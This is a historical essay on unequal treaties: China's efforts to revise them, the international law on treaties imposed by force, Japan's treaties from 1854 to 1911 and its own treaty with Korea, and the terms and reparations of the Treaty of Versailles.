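The government in Beijing, a rival of the Kuomintang, was also under pressure to produce results. On 6 November 1926 it unilaterally ended China's 1865 treaty with Belgium, which gave Belgium, but not China, a right to revise the tariff. China relied on the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, under which a treaty can lapse when the circumstances behind it have fundamentally changed. Belgium took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, established at The Hague under the League of Nations.

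Two lawyers who had spent their careers promoting international law led China's response. *Unshackled?* (All Souls College, 2026) describes the dilemma they faced. Wellington Koo, the foreign minister, had long argued that the world needed a court with authority over sovereign states, but now had to deny that this court had jurisdiction over China. Wang Chonghui, a deputy judge of the same court, first wanted China to stay away, then decided that defying the judges would weaken the law China was counting on, and the committee agreed that China should appear. Craven records that China ultimately refused to take part in the proceedings and argued that any complaint belonged before the League's Assembly.

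China's choice of forum was understandable, but neither the Assembly nor the Court offered it much. The powers whose privileges were at stake could block action in the Assembly. The Court was unlikely to find for China, and there was no procedure for applying the doctrine of changed circumstances. In January 1927 the Court's president ordered provisional measures to protect Belgium's rights until the Court gave judgment. It never did, because Belgium settled with the Kuomintang's new national government in Nanjing, and the two signed a replacement treaty in November 1928.

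The replacement treaty was equal in form, but as ant e's *Inequality and its Afterlives* (2026) explains, Belgium would give up extraterritoriality only as China gradually opened its interior to foreign citizens and capital. The Chinese jurist Zhou Gengsheng attacked the formal reciprocity of such treaties as a cover for continued domination. He had a point, since a clause that lets each country's companies invest freely in the other is worth much more to the country with companies ready to invest. Defenders of the government regarded the exchange as a necessary evil, which was not unreasonable given that China had failed to recover its rights through conferences or the Court.

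### Tariff autonomy and abolition

China regained control of its tariff in 1928 according to Lam, and in 1930 according to Chang and Kao. The United States signed a treaty ending the tariff restrictions in July 1928, but Japan dismissed the treaty as an "empty gesture" and did not reach an agreement with China until 1930. The later date therefore better fits how the most-favored-nation clause worked.

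Extraterritoriality lasted longer. The Nanjing government declared it abolished in December 1929, but Britain and the United States kept it until 1943. By then Japan had conquered Hong Kong, closed Shanghai's International Settlement and begun handing foreign concessions to a Chinese government under its control. Lam describes the handovers as an attempt to separate Chiang Kai-shek, the Kuomintang leader, from his Western allies. They prompted Britain and the United States to negotiate with him. The two countries were giving up rights they could hardly exercise in Japanese-occupied cities, and they needed China as an ally in the war.

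China's release from the unequal treaties resulted mainly from changes in power, so it is a weak example of peaceful revision, even though the parties signed new treaties. The same was true of Turkey, which won a similar release at Lausanne in 1923 after fighting for it. China had spent years trying to meet the powers' legal conditions, but the powers made the final concession when they no longer cared about those conditions.

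The territorial clauses remained in force. Chiang also wanted the New Territories back, but in 1943 he had to accept a new British treaty that left them out. Two years later, at Yalta, Roosevelt secretly promised Stalin a lease on Port Arthur without consulting Chiang. Hong Kong returned to China only in 1997, when the 99-year lease on the New Territories ran out, under terms Britain and China had agreed in 1984.

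Hong Kong's inhabitants had little say under either government. At a conference in 1942, the British official David MacDougall asked the Chinese delegates whether the wishes of Hong Kong's citizens might have something to do with its future. They answered that the question did not arise. MacDougall later said he attached no importance to having his remark in the minutes.

### The law on treaties imposed by force

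Nineteenth-century lawyers could offer China little because their tradition had never treated inequality as a defect in a treaty. *Equal or Unequal* (Li, 2016) traces the term "unequal treaty" to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who in 1625 called a treaty unequal when the two sides received different advantages. Such a treaty could even favor the weaker side, as when a strong state promised help and asked for nothing in return. Grotius also accepted unjust treaties that victors imposed on the defeated as valid. In the eighteenth century, Christian von Wolff likewise thought a treaty was valid whether or not it was fair, as long as nothing was wrong with how it was agreed.

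Henry Wheaton, an American whose textbook Chinese officials used in translation, gave the best reason for this position. He accepted that violence voids a private contract, but argued that if a defeated nation could repudiate the peace it signed, the winner would have no reason to accept its surrender, and wars could end only in the "utter subjugation and ruin of the weaker party". Losers therefore benefit when winners can rely on their promises. The argument is much weaker for a commercial treaty with no time limit, since a winner can be secure enough to stop fighting without controlling the loser's customs duties for a century.

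States had a recognized way out of imposed treaties, but only once they had become strong. Craven quotes a 1919 article by a writer named Elliott, who thought states recognized such treaties on the understanding that the injured party would repudiate them once it had enough military power. Russia had done something close to this in 1870, when it rejected the limits on its Black Sea forces that it had accepted after the Crimean War. The other powers declared in response that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties, and then accepted the change.

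After the First World War, lawyers tried to separate the politics of treaty revision from the law of contracts. On the political side, Article 19 of the League of Nations Covenant allowed the Assembly to advise members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable, or international conditions that endangered peace. The Assembly could only advise, and China's appeals to Article 19 had very little success. The legal doctrine of changed circumstances became correspondingly narrow. In a 1932 case about French customs zones near Geneva, the Permanent Court indicated that a change could matter only if the negotiators had treated the original circumstances as central. That did not help a state whose main complaint was that it had signed under threat.

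The law on treaties obtained by force changed because the law on war did. As long as states could lawfully go to war, lawyers struggled to explain why a treaty won by war should be void. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 banned the threat or use of force against other states, with exceptions such as self-defense. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties therefore makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles.

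That rule covers only unlawful force, so a state that has fought in self-defense may still dictate terms to the attacker. Article 75 also preserves any treaty obligations that an aggressor incurs from measures taken under the Charter. An imposed settlement can therefore be valid today if the winner used force lawfully, even if the loser had no free choice.

Article 52 does not cover economic pressure, which the delegates at Vienna condemned in a separate declaration without making it a ground for voiding a treaty. Threats are also hard to prove. In a 1973 ruling on a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland, the International Court of Justice required clear evidence of coercion and did not think the presence of warships offshore was enough. Craven concludes that a treaty like Nanjing might be void under the modern rule, unless Britain could pass off its war as self-defense. Siam signed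 its treaties with the Opium Wars in mind and foreign warships nearby, but those treaties might well be valid under the same rule.

The new rule did not undo the old treaties either. Article 4 limits the Convention to treaties that states conclude after it enters into force for them. It makes an exception for rules that bound states independently of the Convention, and the ban on coerced treaties is arguably one. But that ban depends on the ban on aggressive war, which did not exist in 1842 or 1901, and international lawyers normally judge an act by the law in force at the time. They also have a practical reason to do so here, because voiding every treaty that followed a war would put many of the world's borders in doubt.

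### Why "unequal treaty" never became a legal category

China's unequal treaties reduced the country's standing as a sovereign state, followed from force or the fear of it, and gave nearly all the rights to one side. Critics objected to all three features, which do not always occur together. The first peace with France in 1814 was imposed but had rather mild terms, and a government that badly needs a loan can freely sign a very lopsided treaty.

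China's two main parties defined "unequal treaty" differently. Lam's 2023 paper reports that in 1924 the Kuomintang defined it by content, listing leased territories, consular jurisdiction, foreign control of customs and political rights that infringed on China's sovereignty. The Communist Party defined it by how the treaty was made, calling a treaty unequal if one side had used coercion and unjust methods to impose unequal obligations. Li draws a similar distinction between substantive and procedural inequality and notes that the Vienna Convention addresses only the procedural kind.

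Substantive inequality is very hard to measure. States rarely exchange like for like, as Li observes, and a state may make a concession in one agreement in return for a benefit in another. Lawyers could not require every treaty to be reciprocal either, because that would void treaties such as the Genocide Convention, whose parties do not exchange advantages with each other. Ian Sinclair, a British authority on treaty law, feared that recognizing economic duress would put at risk any treaty between a rich country and a poor one.

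Craven accepts that these are real difficulties but points out that the skeptics' arguments contradict each other. Some dismiss the problem because inequality is everywhere and no law could remove it, while others say that the end of colonialism and the ban on coerced treaties have already removed it. Craven suspects that lawyers who use both arguments are avoiding the question of how far their field still depends on unequal power.

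China's practice has not helped to establish a general rule. Lam finds that the People's Republic invokes the doctrine only for historical treaties in which China saw itself as the weaker party, such as the three that defined Hong Kong's territory. China is now the lessee in the best-known 99-year lease of recent years, on the port of Hambantota in Sri Lanka.

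## Japan's unequal treaties, 1854–1911

Japan's treaties with the Western powers closely resembled China's, but Japan had not lost a war before it signed the main ones, and it got out of them much sooner. The foreign consular courts in Japan closed in 1899, while Britain and the United States did not give up theirs in China until 1943. By 1899 Japan had obtained its own consular jurisdiction in Korea.

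### What Japan conceded

In March 1854 the shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan in the emperor's name, signed a treaty with Commodore Matthew Perry, who had arrived with an American naval squadron. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) describes modest terms. Japan opened Shimoda and Hakodate to American ships for shelter and supplies, accepted a consul at Shimoda and agreed to most-favored-nation treatment. It granted no right to trade and no clear immunity from Japanese courts.

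Russia's treaty of February 1855 did include extraterritoriality, but for both sides. The Russian negotiator, Admiral Putiatin, could hardly insist on more. An earthquake had damaged his ship, and the British navy was hunting Russian vessels because of the Crimean War. Cortazzi and colleagues suggest that the Japanese may have responded well to him because he was powerless and therefore humble.

In 1858, the American consul, Townsend Harris, used reports of British operations in China to press the shogunate for a commercial treaty. Japan could not have resisted a strong foreign fleet, so although it had fought no war, it negotiated under a threat that China's war made credible. The *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, required Japan to open four more ports, granted Americans extraterritoriality without granting it to Japan in return, and fixed Japan's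 customs duties in a schedule.

The treaty was still milder than those China signed at about the same time. Japan ceded no land and paid no indemnity. It banned opium imports, and its officials could seize any opium over four pounds on an American ship. Around most of the open ports, Americans could travel no more than ten *ri*, or about 24 miles, whereas China had to let foreigners travel inland. Japan charged a 20% duty on most imports that the schedule did not list, while China could charge only 5%. Japan also gained the right to buy American warships.

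Lord Elgin reached Japan in August 1858, straight from negotiating at Tianjin, with instructions to base Britain's treaty on the Chinese one. He had too little time for that, so he used Harris's text instead, but he got cotton and woollen goods, both British exports, added to the list of imports taxed at only 5%.

Japan lost most of its tariff advantage in 1866. A convention with Britain, France, the United States and the Netherlands set a general duty of 5%, so the duty on a $100 shipment that had been charged $20 fell to about $5. The preamble to the *Tariff Convention between Japan, France, Great Britain, Netherlands and the United States*, in "The World and Japan" Database, attributes the change partly to Japan's wish to promote trade. It also mentions a written promise that the four countries' representatives had obtained on a "visit to Osaka" in November 1865. Japan had signed the treaties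 of 1854 and 1858 without a war, but the harsher tariff came after a British fleet had bombarded Kagoshima in 1863 over the killing of a British merchant by samurai.

### How the shogunate bargained

Britain's first minister to Japan, Rutherford Alcock, found the shogunate's officials weak, evasive and often deceitful. Auslin, in *Negotiating with Imperialism*, argues that they used negotiation to defend Japan's interests and were not incompetent. Their handling of Kanagawa fits his argument well. The 1858 treaty opened Kanagawa, on the country's main highway, but the officials prepared a settlement at the fishing village of Yokohama, where they could control who came and went. Alcock protested, but British merchants liked the site and moved in.

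The officials even won a delay because they could not keep order. Attacks on foreigners were so common that Alcock supported Japan's request, and in 1862 Britain agreed to wait five more years for Japan to open two ports and the cities of Edo (now Tokyo) and Osaka to foreign residents. In return, Japan removed various trade restrictions and lowered some duties.

The shogunate may also have seen consular courts as less of a defeat than later Japanese governments did. *The British Courts and Extra-territoriality in Japan, 1859-1899*, a Japan Society review of a book by Christopher Roberts, reports his view that the shogunate readily accepted the courts because it wanted as little as possible to do with foreigners. If consuls were responsible for their own people, there would also be fewer incidents that might bring in a foreign navy.

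The historian Warren Cohen, praising Auslin's book, credits the Japanese with achieving their main goal of protecting their territory. Japan did keep its territory, but foreign demand for it was low. Britain cared much more about China in the 1850s, and Elgin had orders to avoid using force in Japan. Skillful bargaining probably improved terms that would have been fairly limited anyway.

### The long wait for revision

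In 1868 a new government, ruling in the name of the Meiji emperor, replaced the shogunate and inherited its treaties. The treaties had no expiry date, but Harris's had a revision procedure. After 4 July 1872, either government could give a year's notice and have commissioners from both sides revise the text. This entitled Japan only to a negotiation, since the old terms stayed in force until both sides agreed to change them. Hymans (2014) writes in *Why Recognize?* that the treaties had no provision for review, expiry or termination, but this is wrong about review in Harris's treaty.

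In 1871 Japan sent a large mission to the United States and Europe, led by a senior minister, Iwakura Tomomi, to try to renegotiate its treaties. The mission failed to win revision and spent much of its time studying Western law, industry and government.

In the 1880s Japan's leaders offered the powers a compromise. They would replace the consular courts with mixed courts of foreign and Japanese judges, and submit Japan's new legal codes to the powers for approval. American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan* attributes the failure of these plans to strong popular opposition in Japan. The objection is understandable, since foreigners would have given up their own courts but gained a say over the courts that served everyone in Japan. The opposition also meant that the government could no longer settle the matter by signing whatever the powers would accept.

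Japan then tried to win over the powers one at a time. In 1888 Mexico agreed to an equal treaty, giving up extraterritoriality in return for its citizens' right to travel, trade and live in the Japanese interior. Britain and France immediately claimed the same rights under their most-favored-nation clauses, without giving up their consular courts. Hymans notes that they didn't press the claim very hard, because they thought the Mexican treaty was practically harmless. But Japan could expect the same response whenever it offered one country concessions in return for equal treatment. In February 1889 the American minister in Tokyo signed a treaty that would have ended consular courts in five years. His successor opposed it, and the US secretary of state never sent it to the Senate.

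Britain finally agreed to a new treaty on 16 July 1894. The *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* ("The World and Japan" Database) abolished British jurisdiction in Japan and placed the foreign settlements under Japanese local government. In return, British subjects could live and trade throughout the country. These changes would not take effect for at least five years.

The treaty was still unequal on tariffs. An annex limited Japan's duties on listed British goods to between 5% and 15%, and Britain accepted no such list for Japanese goods. But after only twelve years either side could end the new treaty with a year's notice, so Japan would no longer need Britain's consent to leave.

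Other countries followed, including the United States in November 1894. The American treaty took effect on 17 July 1899, but France's did not until 4 August. According to the U.S. State Department's published correspondence, French citizens could use the most-favored-nation clause during those eighteen days to claim the new rights of other foreigners while keeping their consular courts and their exemption from Japanese taxes.

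Japan regained control of its tariff in 1911, when the twelve-year term ended. It had defeated Russia in 1905 and negotiated with more confidence than before, according to Cortazzi and colleagues, but it made some concessions to Britain, its ally for almost a decade.

### Military strength and legal reform

According to the Japan Society, Japanese high schools teach that the country recovered its sovereignty through its victories over China and Russia. Kayaoglu (2007), comparing Japan with China in *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, finds instead that Western decisions to keep or abolish extraterritoriality depended on whether a country had built a state-run legal system, and that neither power nor culture explains them.

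| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1894 | Britain and Japan sign the new treaty; parts of Japan's new codes are not yet in force |
| 1 August 1894 | Japan declares war on China |
| Mid-September 1894 | Japan drives Chinese forces out of Korea |
| 22 November 1894 | The United States signs its new treaty |
| April 1895 | China and Japan make peace |
| July–August 1899 | The new treaties take effect and consular courts close |
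| 1905 | Japan defeats Russia |
| 1911 | Japan regains control of its tariff |

Japan's victory over China cannot explain the British treaty, because Britain signed it about two weeks before Japan declared war. Britain supported China when the war began, as Skřivan and Skřivan (2016) point out in *Great Powers and the Sino-Japanese War 1894–1895*, so it had not picked Japan as the likely winner and sided with it. Even at the time, an American newspaper article, *The Anglo Japanese Treaty*, wrongly presented the revision as following the announcement of Japan's victories.

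Hymans suggests a less direct way that strength may have mattered. In the early 1890s Japan's navy had more money to buy ships, just as the British government was increasingly eager to help its naval shipbuilders export, and he argues that this influenced when Britain agreed. If he is right, Japan's military spending helped because it made Japan a valuable customer, not because Britain feared defeat.

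The best evidence for the legal explanation is a note that the Japanese negotiator, Viscount Aoki, gave Britain on the day the treaty was signed. In the note, as printed in The Hongkong Government Gazette's *Exchange of Notes*, Japan promised not to bring the treaty into operation until the suspended parts of its codes were in force. Britain would hardly have wanted this promise if Japanese law had been only an excuse for delay. The new civil code took effect in July 1898, and the treaty took effect a year later.

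Legal reform alone does not explain why Britain agreed in 1894. Japan had been reforming since the 1860s, and in 1889 an American minister already considered a five-year transition safe enough. Legal reform also does not explain the tariff, because doubts about Japanese judges might justify a separate court for a British sailor but not a 5% limit on import duties.

Hymans combines the two explanations. He thinks legal reform made Japan eligible for recognition and British self-interest determined how quickly it came. His account fits the dates better than either explanation alone, though such a flexible theory is hard to refute with one case. Strength was also part of the British standard. In the 1820s the foreign secretary, George Canning, drew up questions for deciding whether to recognize the new states of Latin America. One was whether a state could defend itself against attack from Europe.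 Hymans reports that these questions became the Foreign Office's routine test for recognition.

Siam is a better comparison than China for separating the effects of military strength and legal reform, because China lagged behind Japan in both, while Siam reformed its laws but remained weak. By Craven's account, Britain ended extraterritoriality in Siam in 1909, and the United States agreed to do so in 1920 but reserved the right to reverse this until five years after Siam's new codes came into force. A weak state could therefore escape extraterritoriality through legal reform, but Siam also ceded four territories on the Malay Peninsula to Britain in 1909, so reform alone may not have been enough.

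### Korea and the Liaodong peninsula

Japan signed a treaty with Korea on 26 February 1876, while it was still trying to escape its own unequal treaties. Under the first article of the *Treaty of Peace and Friendship*, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, Korea was an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan. This denied China's claim to be Korea's overlord, though it sounded generous to Korea. Most of the practical rights went to Japan. Korea had to open two ports in addition to Busan and let any Japanese mariner survey its coast. Japanese residents of the ports received extraterritoriality, but Koreans in Japan did not. The treaty had no revision procedure.

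Korean historians have traditionally stressed that their government signed the treaty under compulsion. Grishina's *Reevaluating the Circumstances Surrounding the Conclusion of the 1876 Ganghwa Treaty* re-examines that view. A Japanese warship had certainly fought Korean shore batteries near Ganghwa Island in September 1875.

When Japan obtained consular jurisdiction in Korea in 1876, neither country had a modern legal system. This weakens the defence that Japan objected to extraterritoriality only over countries with modern legal systems, a principle Western governments used constantly. Inoue Kaoru, one of the two Japanese signatories of the 1876 treaty, went on to serve as foreign minister and, within about ten years of signing it, led the failed talks to abolish consular jurisdiction in Japan. His government evidently objected to Japan's place among the states subject to such treaties,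 but was willing to use them itself. The Japanese public may have had different objections.

The great powers were no more principled when Japan defeated China. The Treaty of Shimonoseki of April 1895 gave Japan the Liaodong peninsula, in southern Manchuria, among other gains. Within a week, in the Triple Intervention, Russia, Germany and France advised Japan to give the peninsula back. They argued that Japanese control would threaten Beijing and make Korean independence meaningless. Japan could not fight all three at once, so it returned the peninsula in exchange for a larger indemnity.

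All three powers took leases in China in 1898, which suggests they had not objected to taking Chinese land as such. Russia's lease included Port Arthur, at the tip of the peninsula it had told Japan to return. Japan did not object to the practice either. It resented losing territory it had won, but was content to keep Taiwan.

A government that objects only to its own rank may stop complaining once it rises, so its satisfaction is little evidence of whether those still at the bottom accept the arrangement. After defeating Russia in 1905, Japan took over the Port Arthur lease rather than returning the territory to China. It annexed Korea in August 1910, a year before it regained control of its own tariff. The preamble to the *Treaty Regarding the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910), in "The World and Japan" Database, lists "the common weal of the two nations" as one of the aims.

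## The Treaty of Versailles and the other peace terms of 1919–1923

By 1919 Japan had risen to become one of the five principal victors of the First World War, alongside the United States, Britain, France and Italy. Unlike nineteenth-century China or Japan, the defeated Germany had recently been a great power, and it still had the people and industry to become one again. It signed the victors' terms, the *Treaty of Versailles*, on 28 June 1919. The treaty came into force on 10 January 1920, but the United States never joined it. By March 1936 Germany had escaped or broken most of the treaty's main terms, apart from the new borders and the loss of its colonies.

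Historians disagree about why the Treaty of Versailles failed, though people often cite its collapse as proof that a peace dictated by the strong cannot last. The historians' explanations have different implications for dividing in proportion to power.

### What Germany lost and what it signed

According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *World War I*, Germany gave up all its colonies, 13% of its European territory and a tenth of its population, between 6.5 and 7 million people. The historian David Stevenson, quoted in Facing History's *Negotiating Peace*, notes that most of these people were not ethnically German.

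The treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. The arms clauses, in Harvard Law School's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, open by presenting German disarmament as a first step toward "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". The other nations never carried out that general limitation, which gave German governments grounds for complaint.

Germany could not keep troops in the Rhineland, its territory along the French and Belgian borders. Allied troops would occupy the land west of the Rhine for fifteen years, leaving in three stages if Germany complied, and could return if it refused to pay reparations, according to the US State Department's *Section I.—Western Europe (Art. 428 to 432)*. France had wanted to detach this land from Germany but settled for the occupation and promises of British and American help against a German attack. The US Senate never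 considered the American promise, so the British one did not take effect either, according to the US State Department's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*.

In Article 231 Germany accepted responsibility, for itself and its allies, for the loss and damage that their aggression had caused. Germans called this the war-guilt clause, though its drafters had a narrower legal purpose. The US State Department's *Section I.—General Provisions (Art. 231 to 244)* traces its wording to a revision in April 1919 by three advisers, including the economist John Maynard Keynes, who soon became the treaty's most famous critic. Article 231 stated a liability in principle, and Article 232 narrowed it to damage suffered by civilians. In Article 232, reproduced in the German Historical Institute's *Versailles Treaty* (1919), the Allies also acknowledged that Germany lacked the resources to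 make good all the damage.

The German delegation's translation of Article 231 made Germany the *Urheber*, or author, of the losses. Austria and Hungary accepted the same clause in their own treaties without treating it as an admission of guilt. The Allies had not intended it as one, but they did not correct the German reading because they believed Germany was guilty.

On 22 June 1919 the German National Assembly voted 237 to 138 to sign the treaty with a reservation about war guilt. The Allies refused any reservation. The next day the government agreed to sign, but said that it was "yielding to superior force" and still considered the terms unjust.

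### Why 132 billion did not mean 132 billion

Under the treaty, a Reparation Commission controlled by the victors had until May 1921 to fix the total reparations. Time, repeating a French information bureau's history of the dispute, reported that the Allied demand fell from 375 billion gold marks in 1919 to 269 billion in June 1920 and 226 billion in January 1921. In April 1921 the commission announced a total of 132 billion gold marks, or about $33 billion.

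Marks (1978), in *The Myths of Reparations*, describes this figure as a Belgian compromise between higher French and Italian totals and a lower British one. It was the least that public opinion in the continental creditor countries would tolerate. The payment schedule that the Allies issued in London that May divided the debt into three series of bonds, which made most of it nominal.

| Series | Billions of gold marks | Terms |
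|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Germany pays 6% a year, covering interest and gradual repayment |
| B | 38 | The same |
| C | 82 | No payments until the commission is satisfied that Germany's annual payments can cover them |

Under the US State Department's *Schedule of payments, May 5, 1921* (1921), Germany was to pay 2 billion marks a year plus 26% of the value of its exports. The A and B bonds required 3 billion a year, and the total would have risen to 7.9 billion if the commission had issued all the C bonds. One percentage point of the export charge did not go toward the bonds, so Germany would have needed exports of almost 24 billion marks a year to cover what remained after the fixed payment. *Allied Reparations Policy, 1918-1923* puts the country's net national product at 40–42 billion, so those exports would have been well over half of what it produced.

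Allied experts knew this could not happen. Marks calls the C bonds "deliberately designed to be chimerical" and says their main purpose was to persuade voters in the creditor countries that the 132 billion still stood. The real demand was for 50 billion. In April, Germany had offered 50 billion in capital value, or 200 billion spread over annual payments.

Fifty billion was still a heavy burden. After defeating France in 1871, Germany charged it 5 billion francs, which the economist Clifford Thies estimates at about a quarter of France's yearly output. He puts Germany's own bill at twice its yearly output, but he counts the full 132 billion. The A and B bonds came to about nine months of German output on his estimate, and about fifteen months on the lower estimate above. Relative to output, the real demand on Germany was several times heavier than the one on France, though far lighter than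 the full 132 billion would have been.

Germany eventually paid a little over 20 billion marks. Nearly 8 billion of this came before May 1921, mostly as credit for state property in the territory it had given up.

### How the victors divided the payments

In July 1920, at Spa in Belgium, six of the victors agreed how to divide whatever Germany paid. The US State Department's *Agreement between Great Britain, Belgium, France, Italy, Japan and Portugal* (1920) lists the percentages.

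| Recipient | Share of German reparations |
|---|---|
| France | 52% |
| British Empire | 22% |
| Italy | 10% |
| Belgium | 8% |
| Japan | 0.75% |
| Portugal | 0.75% |
| States that had not signed | 6.5% |

The reparations shares mainly reflected war damage, as negotiators had agreed to count it. They resemble merger weights but did not follow strength. Japan was one of the five principal victors and had a powerful navy, yet its share was the same as Portugal's and less than a tenth of Belgium's. Belgium also had first claim on 2.5 billion gold francs.

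Power affected how the Allies counted war damage when they divided reparations. Britain had suffered much less destruction on land than France, so it benefited when the Allies classed war widows' pensions and allowances for soldiers' families as damage to civilians. Marks explains that this raised Britain's share without raising Germany's bill, because the Allies set the bill by what they thought Germany could pay. The smaller allies had less influence. In 1921 France and Britain assigned 5% to the future Yugoslavia out of the 6.5% reserved for non-signatories, leaving 1.5% for Greece, Romania and any others.

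The percentages remained in force longer than the payment schedule. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament in 1926 that they still applied to the reparations part of Germany's payments (Hansard, 1926). Britain did not seriously try to renegotiate the division until 1929, when it won a larger share of a new round of payments. Percentages suited an uncertain total because the victors could cut the bill without renegotiating their shares.

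### How the terms came apart

By January 1923 Germany had missed its coal quotas for the thirty-fourth time in thirty-six months. France and Belgium sent troops into the Ruhr, the center of German heavy industry, despite British objections. The German government paid for a campaign of passive resistance by printing money, and the resulting inflation destroyed the currency. The government gave up the campaign in September.

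Two plans for lower payments followed, both named after the Americans who led the negotiations. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, Germany's payments started at 1 billion marks a year, mostly from a foreign loan, and rose to 2.5 billion over several years. The loan required the help of American bankers, who insisted on terms that made future sanctions against Germany almost impossible. The Young Plan of 1929 lowered the payments again, spread them over fifty-nine years, and let Germany postpone about two-thirds of a typical payment if it was in economic difficulty. In return for accepting the plan, Germany got the occupying troops out of the Rhineland about four and a half years early.

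| Date | Event | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| January 1923 | France and Belgium occupy the Ruhr | By force, after German defaults |
| August 1924 | The Allies and Germany agree to carry out the Dawes Plan | By negotiation |
| August 1929 – January 1930 | They agree to the Young Plan | By negotiation |
| 30 June 1930 | The last occupying troops leave the Rhineland | By negotiation |
| July 1931 | US President Hoover's one-year pause in payments begins | By negotiation |
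| July 1932 | A conference at Lausanne replaces reparations with a final payment that Germany never makes | By an agreement that nobody ratified |
| 16 March 1935 | Germany introduces conscription and plans an army of 36 divisions | By German breach |
| 7 March 1936 | German troops enter the Rhineland | By German breach |

By the time Adolf Hitler came to power in January 1933, the occupation had ended and the economic terms, including reparations, had lapsed through bargaining and exhaustion. Hitler openly broke the military terms. Three months after he introduced conscription, Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35% as strong as Britain's, well beyond what the treaty allowed.

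The League of Nations Council found unanimously, not counting the votes of Germany, France and Belgium, that Germany's move into the Rhineland breached the Treaty of Versailles. It then kept the matter on its agenda until 1939 without acting on it. In January 1937 Hitler formally withdrew Germany's signature from the war guilt clause, which by then had no practical effect.

### Keynes and the injustice of the terms

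Keynes left the British delegation in protest in 1919 and attacked the treaty that December in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*. He argued that the victors had broken the promises on which Germany had agreed to stop fighting, and were demanding more than it could pay. The argument about broken promises had some force. Before the armistice the Allies had told Germany that it would have to compensate civilians for damage to their lives and property. The treaty also charged Germany for soldiers' pensions, which are hard to fit under that heading, even if including them did not increase the total.

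If unjust terms had caused the collapse, Germany should have become more cooperative as the terms grew milder. It did for a while in the 1920s. At Locarno in 1925 Germany freely confirmed its western borders and the ban on troops in the Rhineland, and the next year it joined the League. But in 1929 the nationalist right campaigned for a referendum against the Young Plan, which reduced Germany's payments. Only about 14% of the electorate supported the referendum, but the campaign brought Hitler national attention and funding. The Nazis became the second-largest party in September 1930, less than three months after the last occupying troops left. France had also paid an indemnity after 1815, and the foreign army there had also left early, but no comparable reaction followed.

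Hitler's remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936 counts against a simple version of the injustice theory, because it broke a promise that Germany had repeated voluntarily at Locarno. Hitler had not made that promise himself, and he wanted much more than to reverse Versailles. Fairer terms might have kept him out of power, but it is hard to believe they would have satisfied him once he had it.

The theory is more convincing as a claim about what Germans believed. They could feel cheated by a bill for 132 billion gold marks that nobody expected them to pay, or by a clause they read as a confession of guilt, though its drafters had not intended one. Marks rejects much of Keynes's case, but she too says that Germany regarded reparations as a gratuitous insult throughout.

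The belief that the terms were unjust also weakened the victors, because a British government whose voters held it had little reason to risk soldiers to enforce them. In December 1921 Keynes described some of the remedies he had proposed two years earlier as "now everybody's commonplaces". The historian Stephen Schuker complains that attitudes formed by Keynes's polemic still dominate public opinion despite generations of scholarship.

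On this view, giving each side a share that matches its strength is not enough to make a settlement last. A party that complies only because it is weaker loses its reason to comply when the balance of power shifts. To keep complying, it needs another reason, such as a belief that the rule is fair, and dividing in proportion to strength does not automatically provide one.

### Germany's underlying strength

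Another explanation is that Versailles left Germany strong enough to win back some of what it had lost. The treaty reduced its army for a time but left it with most of its population and industry. Its eastern neighbors were now mostly small or new states, and France had to rebuild the provinces where much of the war had been fought. Marks thinks that the war and the peace together made Germany stronger relative to its immediate neighbors, and that France was inherently weaker than Germany.

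Resentment was common among the defeated states, but only a state with real strength behind it could break the settlement. Hungary bitterly resented losing most of its prewar territory, but it could not overturn the terms alone and recovered land only with German help, starting in 1938. Austria was so poor that it paid no reparations beyond credits for property. Bulgaria had its reparations bill reduced in 1923.

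This explanation supports dividing in proportion to power. Suppose a treaty gives the loser 10% of what was at stake, and starting a new war would do it damage equivalent to another 10%. Just after its defeat it has a 5% chance of winning, so it keeps the treaty. Ten years later its chance has recovered to 40%. After subtracting the damage, it can now expect 30% on average from war, compared with the 10% it has. A share of at least 30% would have removed this incentive to fight, and a fully proportional share of 40% would have left some margin.

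The example also shows why such a division is difficult, since the negotiators must know how strong each side will become as well as how strong it is when they sign. Marks thinks that British leaders in the 1920s consistently underestimated how far Germany could recover and overestimated how long France could stay dominant. The terms also affect how strong each side becomes. If Germany had kept more territory and a larger army in 1919, it would have recovered sooner and might have wanted an even larger share.

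Underlying strength explains the timing less well. Germany had much the same population and industry in 1925, when its government was cooperating at Locarno, as in 1936, when it retook the Rhineland. It initially sent about 30,000 troops, who could hardly have held off a determined French army.

### Mantoux, Marks and the failure to enforce

Those who blame weak enforcement think Germany could have met the terms and that the victors let it avoid them. The French economist Étienne Mantoux made this case in *The Carthaginian Peace*, published posthumously. The podcast Arsenal for Democracy's *AFD Ep 368 Links and Notes* (2021) calls him Keynes's harshest contemporary critic. Mantoux pointed out that industry in Germany had done better than Keynes predicted, and that the country had found enormous sums for rearmament under Hitler. But a dictatorship that spends money on its own factories and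 soldiers does not have to convert it into foreign currency or persuade voters to send it abroad. This evidence shows that Germany had the resources, but it does not prove that an elected government could have handed them over.

Marks has more direct evidence. In the summer of 1921 Germany paid its first billion marks in full while Allied officials held customs posts on its western border and troops occupied an area around Düsseldorf. The Allies then gave up the customs posts, and cash payments soon dwindled. In 1922 Germany paid about 435 million marks in cash, while the schedule had called for total payments of just over 3 billion, though it also delivered goods and the Allies had let it postpone some payments. Allied troops were still at Düsseldorf, so the customs posts may have mattered more than the soldiers, or Germany may have been able to manage one large payment but not a series.

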